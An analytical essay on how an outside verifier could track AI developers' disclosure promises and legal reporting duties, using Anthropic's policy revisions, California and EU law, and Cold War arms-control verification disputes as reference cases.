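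A developer could meet the deadline with a three-page Risk Report. The policy lists required contents, so a verifier could notice if a report left out safeguards altogether, but would have trouble showing that a thinner discussion of safeguards broke the promise.

Anthropic's one firm promise about outside review is to obtain it whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body with oversight duties) can declare a report significantly redacted. Both conditions therefore depend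 on the judgment of the company or its own overseers.

Events in November 2026 exposed a gap in the wording. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The duty to obtain a review, however, depends on whether a model crosses the threshold. If Anthropic's next Risk Report covers only current models and is heavily redacted, with no review, readers could disagree about whether Anthropic had breached that duty.

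Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, has better examples of checkable promises. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. A report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. An archive page keeps the original wording, so a verifier can compare the result with it. Because Anthropic graded itself, the archive is better evidence of the date and wording than of the result.

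The 19 October roadmap contains another dated goal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027. Outsiders will know as soon as that date passes whether the framework is late.

Promises about internal conduct are much harder to check. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a further pledge from Amodei's essay of 30 November. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research on more capable systems. The length of the wait is exact, but nobody outside the company can see when training ends or how the model is used during the wait. The word "experiment" would also let Anthropic drop the practice without breaking its promise. The pledge belongs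 in the register, but the entry becomes useful only if an evaluator inside the company can read the logs.

### How Anthropic rewrote its own baseline

A developer can change its voluntary promises whenever it likes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make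 a strong case for safety. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

GovAI concludes that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, but for a verifier the main consequence is that a developer could comply with its policy in March while doing something that would have violated it in January.

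Version 3.0 weakened the promise about safeguards but introduced the Risk Reports and the roadmap. A verifier that tracked only disclosure would have recorded an improvement. The register should therefore record how each new version changes each row, because a single overall verdict would hide changes in opposite directions.

The later versions also strengthened some disclosure commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The July version added a requirement to disclose each redaction, at least at a high level, which Anthropic says its previous report had already done. It also cut the guaranteed audience for the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because Anthropic considered some information too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It allows a report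 to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so the report can omit a model released in that period.

Anthropic has changed the definition of its research threshold twice since version 3.0. The original wording, to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", could have referred to progress in AI or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it chose progress in AI in version 3.1. In the current policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a normal year, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

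In version 3.4 Anthropic added that the doubling must also be relative to the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose that progress was a ninefold gain a year before then, and that it would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 is 9, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. This is sensible, but the narrower definition also makes the compulsory outside review less likely. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later.

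Anthropic has also changed a rule soon after missing it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. The company explained that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. A verifier could accept this explanation and still record the missed deadline and the extension together.

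Because commitments and disclosure rules can be rewritten, the verifier should save every version and judge conduct by the one in force at the time. It should log each change separately, with its date, its stated reason and whether it narrows or widens what someone receives. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing new versions by the day they take effect and keeping a change log. If a developer quietly replaced a web page, the verifier would have to rely on its own saved copies.

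### What the law requires

Legal duties give the verifier a steadier baseline because a developer cannot change the law on its own. SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part played by outside evaluators. It can publish this information in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment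 of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries stay confidential, as do the incident reports.

SB 53 also makes some promises legally enforceable. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The same promise may therefore be enforceable in one company document but not in another. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic confirms that it uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy.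 A verifier should check which document a company has published to satisfy SB 53 before recording any promise as legally binding.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that the public can use, including those released since 2022. Their developers must post a high-level summary of the training datasets, covering twelve categories:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
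2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, for which a general range is enough
4. The types of data points
5. Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they contain personal information
8. Whether they contain aggregate consumer information
9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
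10. The period in which the developer collected the data
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the system uses synthetic data

The law has no trade-secret exception, and xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets. In practice, the term "high-level" lets a developer describe its sources in one sentence and give the number of data points as a range.

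The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must publish a summary of their training content on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The template covers the main public and licensed datasets, the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, and the use of customers' data and synthetic data. Providers report the amount of text in one of three bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For a model the size of GPT-3, the rule of thumb for training compute converts this band to about 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues falls within that range, so a summary reporting the middle band cannot show whether training such a model stayed within the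 limit.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must keep technical documentation that includes the model's design, number of parameters and training compute, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The provider cannot withhold it to protect trade secrets, because the Act requires the authorities to keep those confidential. Models with open weights and a free licence are exempt unless they fall in the riskiest class, which by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach that level.

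European duties apply at a far lower level of training compute than California's. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose from roughly 10^23 operations. The invented developer would therefore fall under European law if it sold its model in Europe, whether the true figure was 6 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. It would have no duties under SB 53 in either case, because that law applies only above a hundred times the treaty limit.

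From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols, with redactions allowed on grounds similar to California's, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. Illinois's SB 315 needs separate rows in the register, because deadlines can differ even between similar state laws. For example, a report that is on time in California can be late in New York.

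Laws can change too. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and one complaint on Calvin's list is that Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. If such a bill passed, several rows could disappear from every developer's register at once, even if the developers' conduct stayed the same.

### What developers may redact

A missing passage is a departure only if the rules did not allow the developer to remove it. SB 53 permits redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the interests it lists. The developer decides what is necessary, but it must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so a verifier can still request the missing passage during that time.

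Anthropic's own policy is looser, because it lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons to redact but does not limit redaction to these. Legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, so the company could create a reason to redact by signing a confidentiality clause. Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete report but may not reveal proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, so even a full outside review would not make the training compute public.

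The most detailed evidence of how this works comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but they could disclose that it had done so and whether their findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic let them share their main conclusions but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster.

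METR's statement is more useful than a company's own note on its redactions, because METR had read the missing material and could tell readers how much it mattered. A register should record these statements so that readers can compare them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. So giving METR access does not always lead to heavy redaction. But the October assessment went deeply into how Anthropic speeds up its own research, and this difference in subject may explain the difference in redactions.

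Redaction rules do not cover evidence that a developer never put in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Yet the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and published only summaries of the results. METR (2026) had concluded, in its review of that section, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The register should include a note for evidence that a developer summarises but does not publish, or a report like this one will look complete.

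### A register for one developer

The table applies the five columns to Anthropic as of early December 2026 and adds a sixth on whether outsiders could see that Anthropic had missed the deadline. "SB 53 grounds" means trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws.

| Item | Audience | Deadline | Permitted redactions | Promise or law | Could outsiders see a missed deadline? |
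|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, public version | Public | Every 3–6 months; next by February 2027 | Any reason, but Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Promise | Yes |
| Risk Report, full version | At least 200 employees | None stated | None | Promise | No |
| Analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | Public | 30 days after Anthropic determines that it is riskier | None stated | Promise | No |
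| Outside review of a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model | Public | Anthropic asks for it within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report | Confidential details such as architecture, cost and size | Promise | In part |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | Probably the public | 15 January 2027 | None stated | Promise | Yes |
| Safety framework and material changes to it | Public | 30 days after a change | SB 53 grounds | Law (SB 53) | In part |
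| Risk summaries for a new frontier model | Public | Day of release | SB 53 grounds | Law (SB 53) | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that Anthropic sets and gives the office in writing | None stated | Law (SB 53) | No |
| Critical safety incident report | Same office | 15 days after discovery | None stated | Law (SB 53) | No |
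| Training-data documentation | Public | Day of release | None stated, but ranges are enough | Law (AB 2013) | Yes |
| Training-data summary | Public | Day of release in the EU | Size in bands; general descriptions | Law (EU AI Act) | Yes |
| Technical documentation, including compute | EU AI Office | On request | None for trade secrets | Law (EU AI Act) | No |

Outsiders could recognise a missed deadline in five of the twelve rows, and all five concern public documents. In the rows on internal models, incidents and compute, disclosures go to a government office or depend on Anthropic's private judgment. An international verifier without access to those offices could not tell whether Anthropic had filed on time.

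Only the last row contains the number of operations in a training run. If the invented developer sells its model in Europe, it must have that figure on file, even though its lawyers refused to give it to the verifier. The AI Office could not pass the figure on because of its duty of confidentiality. But the developer could no longer claim that it had never calculated the number, and the verifier could ask why the figure is available to one regulator in confidence but not to another on the same terms.

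## How earlier arms-control agreements treated existing secrecy

Governments negotiating limits on missiles, germ weapons and nuclear material had to decide how much existing secrecy to accept, and their disputes show what happens when two sides disagree about a baseline.

### The 1972 exemption for current practices

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement stopped both sides from building more silos for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections. Each side watched the other through "national technical means", chiefly satellites, radars and listening stations. The negotiators never defined the term. According to *Technology and politics*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace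 Research Institute, American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems and feared that an incomplete list would leave the unlisted ones unprotected.

Both agreements banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" but specified that the ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Existing practice thus became the baseline for construction work, and a side had grounds to complain only if the other began to hide more than before.

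Neither agreement listed the current practices, so each side had to rely on its own record of what the other was doing in 1972. In the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance*, Connor (1976) forwarded a Defense Department paper on the disputes that followed.

American intelligence had seen the Soviet Union conceal strategic weapons work since the 1960s, and the concealment increased substantially in 1974. In early 1975 the Americans raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum the two governments had set up for such questions. They gave three examples: concealment at missile test ranges, probably connected with a new mobile missile; a cover over equipment at an ABM test range; and covers over sections of submarine hull. According to the paper, none of this prevented the United States from verifying the agreements. The Americans complained because they worried about where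 the trend might lead.

The Soviet side replied that none of the examples broke either agreement and that there was no expanding pattern. It also said it was building submarines as it always had, and that American shipyards used covers too. This was a strong reply on submarines, because the agreements exempted construction practices, but a weaker one on the test ranges, because the exemption does not mention testing.

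By April 1975 American analysts had concluded that some of the earlier practices had stopped and concealment no longer seemed to be expanding, so the United States closed the discussion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) credits American persistence in the commission. That may be right, but the Soviet Union might have removed some of the covers anyway once it finished the work beneath them.

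It is hard to know why a party changes its behaviour after being questioned. In another dispute, the Americans asked why an air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles in flight, which could have been a banned test. The tracking stopped within weeks. The paper that Connor forwarded treats this as support for the view that the Soviet Union had been circumventing the ABM Treaty, but a compliant party might also drop a harmless practice to end an argument. A verifier should be equally careful about drawing conclusions when a developer restores a missing table to its system card after someone asks about it.

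The United States had put shelters over its Minuteman missile silos during building work since 1962, but in 1972 it began using eight shelters of a new design. The Soviet Union complained in 1973 and again in 1975. The Americans explained that the shelters kept conditions suitable for welding and curing concrete. This was probably true, but the Soviet side maintained that the shelters hid the work from satellites, and the two governments were still arguing in January 1976. A change in practice can deprive the other side of information even when it has an innocent explanation. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with this problem by banning any silo shelter that impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

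The ABM Treaty allowed ABM radars at "current" test ranges, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a list of those ranges. Before signing the treaty, the United States gave the Soviet side a list of both countries' ranges. The Soviet negotiators neither confirmed nor corrected it, saying that each side could identify the ranges with its own technical means. In 1975 the Americans found a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, which was not on the list. They could not use the list to prove a violation because they could not show that the Soviet Union had accepted it. A verifier that compiles a developer's usual disclosures without asking the developer to confirm them would have the same difficulty.

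Some signs of possible violations had unrelated causes. In the autumn of 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected several events in the Soviet Union that could have been laser interference, which both agreements prohibited. Analysts concluded that the satellite had probably seen large fires at broken gas pipelines. The U.S. government avoided making an embarrassing charge because it looked for other causes before accusing anyone.

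The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also noticed a gap in SALT II, which would permit a party to change its practices in ways that made monitoring harder but fell short of deliberate concealment. The committee recommended that analysts prepare a list of "warning signs" in advance, by studying what Soviet negotiators had tried to protect and by asking outside experts to invent ways of cheating. Such expectations are more useful if written down beforehand, because an analyst who already suspects a party can find something odd in almost any change.

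### Encrypted missile tests

Under SALT II, each side could introduce only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A modified missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from the old one's by more than 5%. Satellites can count silos, but they can't measure throw-weight, which is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys.

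Telemetry is the data that a missile sends back by radio during a test flight so that engineers can see how it performed. In its March 1984 newsletter, the Federation of American Scientists describes 40 to 60 channels of data, including speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of warheads. Anyone with a suitable antenna can record the broadcast.

Analysts can work out a missile's mass from these data by dividing thrust by acceleration. Suppose the last stage produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and accelerates at 50 metres per second squared just before its fuel runs out. The remaining mass is 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for half of that, the throw-weight is 1,000 kilograms, and the 5% limit allows a change of only 50 kilograms. A 2.5% error in the thrust estimate would be enough to hide such a change, so losing even a few channels could matter.

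The telemetry a missile broadcasts during a test also helps a rival estimate its accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and both sides wanted to hide. The Soviet Union therefore had a legitimate reason to encrypt telemetry. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had also encrypted data from tests of some shorter-range missiles and one intercontinental missile. It had recorded some data in capsules that it recovered after the flight, so that data could not be intercepted.

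SIPRI dates the start of Soviet encryption to the mid-1970s, after Soviet spies had learned how much American satellites could pick up, and says that it began in earnest in 1977. Encryption was already normal by the time of the heavy SS-18 missile tests in July and December 1978, but those tests alarmed the Americans because the Soviet Union had for the first time encrypted data that would help them determine throw-weight.

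The CIA wanted a complete ban on encrypting telemetry, but other American negotiators thought the United States might want to encrypt data from its own tests, and their government never formally proposed a ban. The compromise in SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry except when this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said in 1979 that his country would not encrypt the information essential to verification.

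The Soviet Union encrypted much more of its telemetry after 1981. Estimates reported in the newsletter range from 30% to 98%, and SIPRI cites press reports of 100% for some tests of a new missile, the SS-X-25. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the encryption rule. The United States had never ratified SALT II and had announced in 1981 that it would not, so the accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) calls the encryption a breach of a legal obligation before 1981 and, after that, a breach of the Soviet promise to abide by the treaty anyway. Reagan repeated the charge in February 1985 and added that the Soviet Union had not provided satisfactory explanations (Reagan Library, 1985).

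According to a press report in the CIA's online archive, a Soviet official rejected the American charge in the Standing Consultative Commission and added that neither side had strict obligations under an unratified treaty. He also asked the Americans to specify what information they could not collect. They refused, because the answer would have revealed the limits of their equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman publicly dismissed the American accusations of treaty violations as unsubstantiated.

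Under SALT II, the United States could not easily prove that Soviet encryption of telemetry impeded verification without revealing what American analysts could and could not measure. If the Soviet Union encrypted 30 of 50 channels, for example, the United States would have to show that the other 20, combined with its radars and satellites, did not determine the throw-weight to within 5%. A list of necessary channels would have avoided this problem, but SALT II did not contain one. A staff report to the Senate had pointed out that the two sides had no agreed criteria for deciding when a loss of telemetry impedes verification.

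The Federation of American Scientists thought the United States was probably justified in alleging a violation, but that it should name the channels it needed. Naming them would reveal little, it argued, because if the Soviet Union was already encrypting them, it evidently knew they were important. SIPRI was more sympathetic to the American refusal to name the channels, since a list would also show how far the United States depended on telemetry. SIPRI's argument is stronger, because a party can encrypt a channel without knowing whether its rival has another way to get the same information. The Soviet request for a list may have been sincere, but it would also have been a good way to gather intelligence.

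An AI verifier could get into a similar argument. If it complains that a developer's redactions prevent it from checking a training run, the developer can ask which details it needs. The answer may reveal how the verifier estimates compute, and a developer in breach could use that information to falsify its records.

It is also unclear what the encryption showed about the missiles. Washington suspected that the SS-X-25 was a second new type, which SALT II prohibited, and the encryption could have been meant to hide this. SIPRI considered that a clumsy way to cheat, since heavy encryption was bound to attract attention. It suggested other motives, including the protection of military secrets, a response to supposed American violations, disputes within the Soviet leadership, and pressure on the United States to ratify the treaty. The American government charged the Soviet Union separately over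 the encryption, under a different rule, and could make that charge without proving that the missile was illegal. In 1984 it called the missile a "probable violation". The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) called it a definite violation, citing evidence from two years of tests. Soviet officials maintained that the SS-X-25 was not a new type.

In 1986 Reagan abandoned SALT II, citing encryption among other violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two governments had closed the 1975 concealment dispute in a private forum within about three months, but the encryption dispute became public and never ended. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) argues from a later treaty's collapse that compliance disputes become harder to resolve once they are public. Publicity probably made the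 encryption dispute worse, but the rule on encryption was vague from the start, and the Reagan administration waited until 1983 to press the issue in the commission.

### How START I removed the need to infer

In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, the two sides stopped trying to distinguish harmful from harmless encryption. With limited exceptions, each had to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile tests unencrypted. The protocol, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, also required each side to give the other recordings within about two months of each test, with a summary of what was on each tape. The recordings had to include data stored in capsules if the testing side recovered them.

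After that, a missing tape was itself a breach. The United States no longer had to show that it needed a particular channel, so it could object without revealing anything about its equipment. In return, each side had to give up data about missile accuracy that it had spent years trying to protect. Both governments accepted this in 1991, when relations were much better than they had been in 1984.

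Later negotiators relaxed the duty to share missile-test telemetry when they no longer needed it. New START, which took effect in 2011, did not limit throw-weight, and the parties exchanged telemetry on at most five tests a year. For an AI agreement, training compute is the obvious equivalent of telemetry, and a duty to declare it would work in the same way.

### Missing returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

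The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they expanded the list of topics. The returns are due by 15 April and cover topics including high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Members have made a political commitment to submit them, but face no penalty if they don't.

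For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members sent a return. By the early 2020s, roughly 100 of about 185 members were sending one each year. Many of the rest are small states with no relevant laboratories and no official whose job is to fill in the forms.

Suppose five of the 85 members that sent no return were hiding weapons programmes. A verifier that treated a missing return as a warning would have to investigate 80 innocent states as well as the five, and would still miss any guilty state that sent its forms on time. The Soviet Union, for example, took part from the first exchange in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

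A verifier can infer more when a state stops submitting returns after twenty years than when it has never submitted any, because the first state has shown that it can fill in the forms. Even then, the returns may have stopped because the person who compiled them retired. When many states have not responded, a verifier can learn more by sending each a reminder and offering help with the forms than by trying to interpret their silence. Fewer states will still refuse after that, and their refusal will be more informative.

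### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of a secret weapons project largely from papers that were missing from journals. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and then noticed that the American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing entirely.

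Flyorov concluded that these physicists were working in secret on an atomic bomb. He wrote to Soviet science officials and then, in April, to Stalin, arguing that the silence was the best evidence of how much work was being done abroad.

Flyorov was right. The United States had decided on a full-scale effort a few months before, and the army took charge of it that summer as the Manhattan Project. But the papers had begun to disappear in 1940, well before that decision. The physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded colleagues to withhold their results so that Germany could not use them, and a committee of scientists then began to review papers before journals printed them. The American government was spending very little on fission at that time. Anyone who drew Flyorov's conclusion from the missing papers in late 1940 would have overestimated the American work, although physicists in Britain were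 already studying a bomb in secret.

The gap was nonetheless unusually good evidence. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with nearly a hundred papers in 1939 alone, and it vanished from the journals while other subjects remained. Many physicists had moved to radar work, which could explain why particular names were missing but not why a whole subject was. Commercial secrecy, the usual explanation for silence in AI, hardly existed in nuclear physics. Albergotti described leading AI companies cutting back on publication in 2024. Anyone applying Flyorov's reasoning to them would have inferred a race for customers, which the companies were already advertising.

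Under an agreement that banned a line of research, a halt in publication would be weaker evidence of secret work, because researchers who obeyed the ban would also stop publishing. The verifier could learn more from what the researchers did next. If a team that used to publish on a banned training method moved to various other subjects, that would be consistent with compliance. If its members all stayed at the same company and published nothing, the verifier would have a reason to ask what they were doing.

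Soviet spies in Britain had also been reporting on plans for a uranium bomb since 1941, and their reports probably influenced Stalin's government more than Flyorov's letter did. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that something was secret, but only people with access to the secret could describe it.

### How the Atomic Energy Agency compares declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed system for comparing what a state declares with other information. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Mayhew and colleagues explain that inspectors check the states' declarations by taking samples and measurements, and monitor material between visits with seals and cameras.

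For many years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the agency was already inspecting. The agency then began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. When sources conflict, the agency asks the state to explain, and may then ask for access to a site.

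An early test came in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency took samples from the plant. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations over several years. US satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the agency's board found it in non-compliance.

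North Korea's refusal mattered because the IAEA had found a specific conflict between the country's declaration and the samples, and because North Korea had a duty to resolve it. Without the samples, the refusal would have meant little, since countries normally want to keep inspectors out of military sites. An AI verifier that had only a company's system card would have nothing to compare it with. It would need a second source on the same fact, such as a cloud provider's record of chip use to check against the company's declared compute.

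The broader evaluation has been controversial. In the early 2010s Russia and several other states objected to the agency's plan to tailor inspections to each country. They feared that officials would judge governments on political grounds, that states with identical legal obligations would be treated differently, and that the agency would rely on intelligence from rivals with a motive to mislead it. These concerns were reasonable, particularly the last, because a state often cannot see or answer the intelligence against it.

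Supporters of the change could reply that uniform rules had worked badly. Inspectors went where the declared material was, so they spent most of their effort in countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, while Iraq built its secret programme.

In 2014 the agency responded with a closed list of six factors that it would take into account:

1. The type of safeguards agreement and what the agency has already concluded about the state
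2. The state's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
3. The competence of the national authority that accounts for nuclear material
4. The agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring
5. The nature and extent of the state's cooperation with the agency
6. The agency's own experience of applying safeguards in the state

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a list of factors about each state to plan its inspections. The list includes cooperation, so a state that has often delayed inspectors can expect closer attention. It leaves out a state's political system, alliances and general reputation. The agency still needs evidence about nuclear material or a breached duty before it can report that a state has broken its agreement.

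## Choosing the baseline

In May 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells AI models to businesses, disclosed for the first time that it had trained its Jurassic-2 model with 6 × 10^23 operations. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) gives the figure in the company's answers to the Transparency Index. AI21 also gave the training time (eight weeks), the number of chips (768 from Nvidia and 2,048 from Google) and the size of the dataset (1.2 trillion tokens). A year later the Index team asked about a newer model, Jamba 1.6, and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* lists both compute and training time as "Not Disclosed". AI21 no longer gave the size of its dataset, but it still named its cloud providers and said it had used about 1,500 chips.

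Whether AI21 departed from normal disclosure depends on the baseline. Eleven of the 13 companies in the Index withheld the same figure, so AI21's silence was normal for the industry, though it was a departure from the company's own practice a year earlier. Answering the questionnaire once did not commit AI21 to answering it again, and no agreement obliged it to declare the number to anyone.

A verifier enforcing the limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues would have wanted the missing figure. The larger version of Jamba uses 94 billion parameters on each token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it would reach the limit after about 1.8 trillion tokens, only 1.5 times the size of Jurassic-2's dataset. This estimate is crude because Jamba's design differs from GPT-3's, and it cannot show whether the run exceeded the limit.

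### What other developers do

Comparing a developer with its competitors filters out causes of secrecy that affect them all. Copyright lawsuits over training data, for example, give every company a reason to say less about that data. A verifier that watched only one company might mistake this legal caution for concealment.

This baseline requires someone to put the same questions to every developer at regular intervals. The Transparency Index comes closest to doing this. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), a newer survey by the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. It covers subjects such as usage and incidents, which would not help anyone enforce a limit on training.

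The comparison fails when the companies are too different to share a norm. IBM scored 95 in the Index and xAI scored 14, so their average describes neither. Restricting the group to frontier developers leaves about half a dozen companies. The comparison also fails if breaches are common. If several developers were secretly exceeding a limit, they would all withhold their compute figures, and withholding them would look like normal industry practice.

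Companies can also lower the norm together by disclosing less. Nine of the 13 named whose data centres they had used, so this disclosure is normal. If three of the nine stopped, most companies would not be disclosing this, and a fourth could stop without standing out. The norm of publishing capability results is harder to lower, because 12 companies publish them and six would have to stop before most companies did not.

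Companies can end up with similar disclosures without agreeing to. Wan and colleagues compared the five companies they scored that belong to the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. A verifier could not tell from disclosures alone whether companies had agreed to stay silent or were copying one another.

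### What the developer did before

A developer's own past disclosures can rule out two common excuses. AI21 measured and published its training compute in 2024, so it could not later say that it doesn't know how to measure it or that publishing such a figure is unthinkable. A verifier can ask what has changed since then.

The verifier needs a dated copy of every disclosure for each item and model, with a note of who asked for it. AI21 published its compute because the Index team asked. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. If AI21 had dropped out, its record would have had the same gap in compute, but for a different reason.

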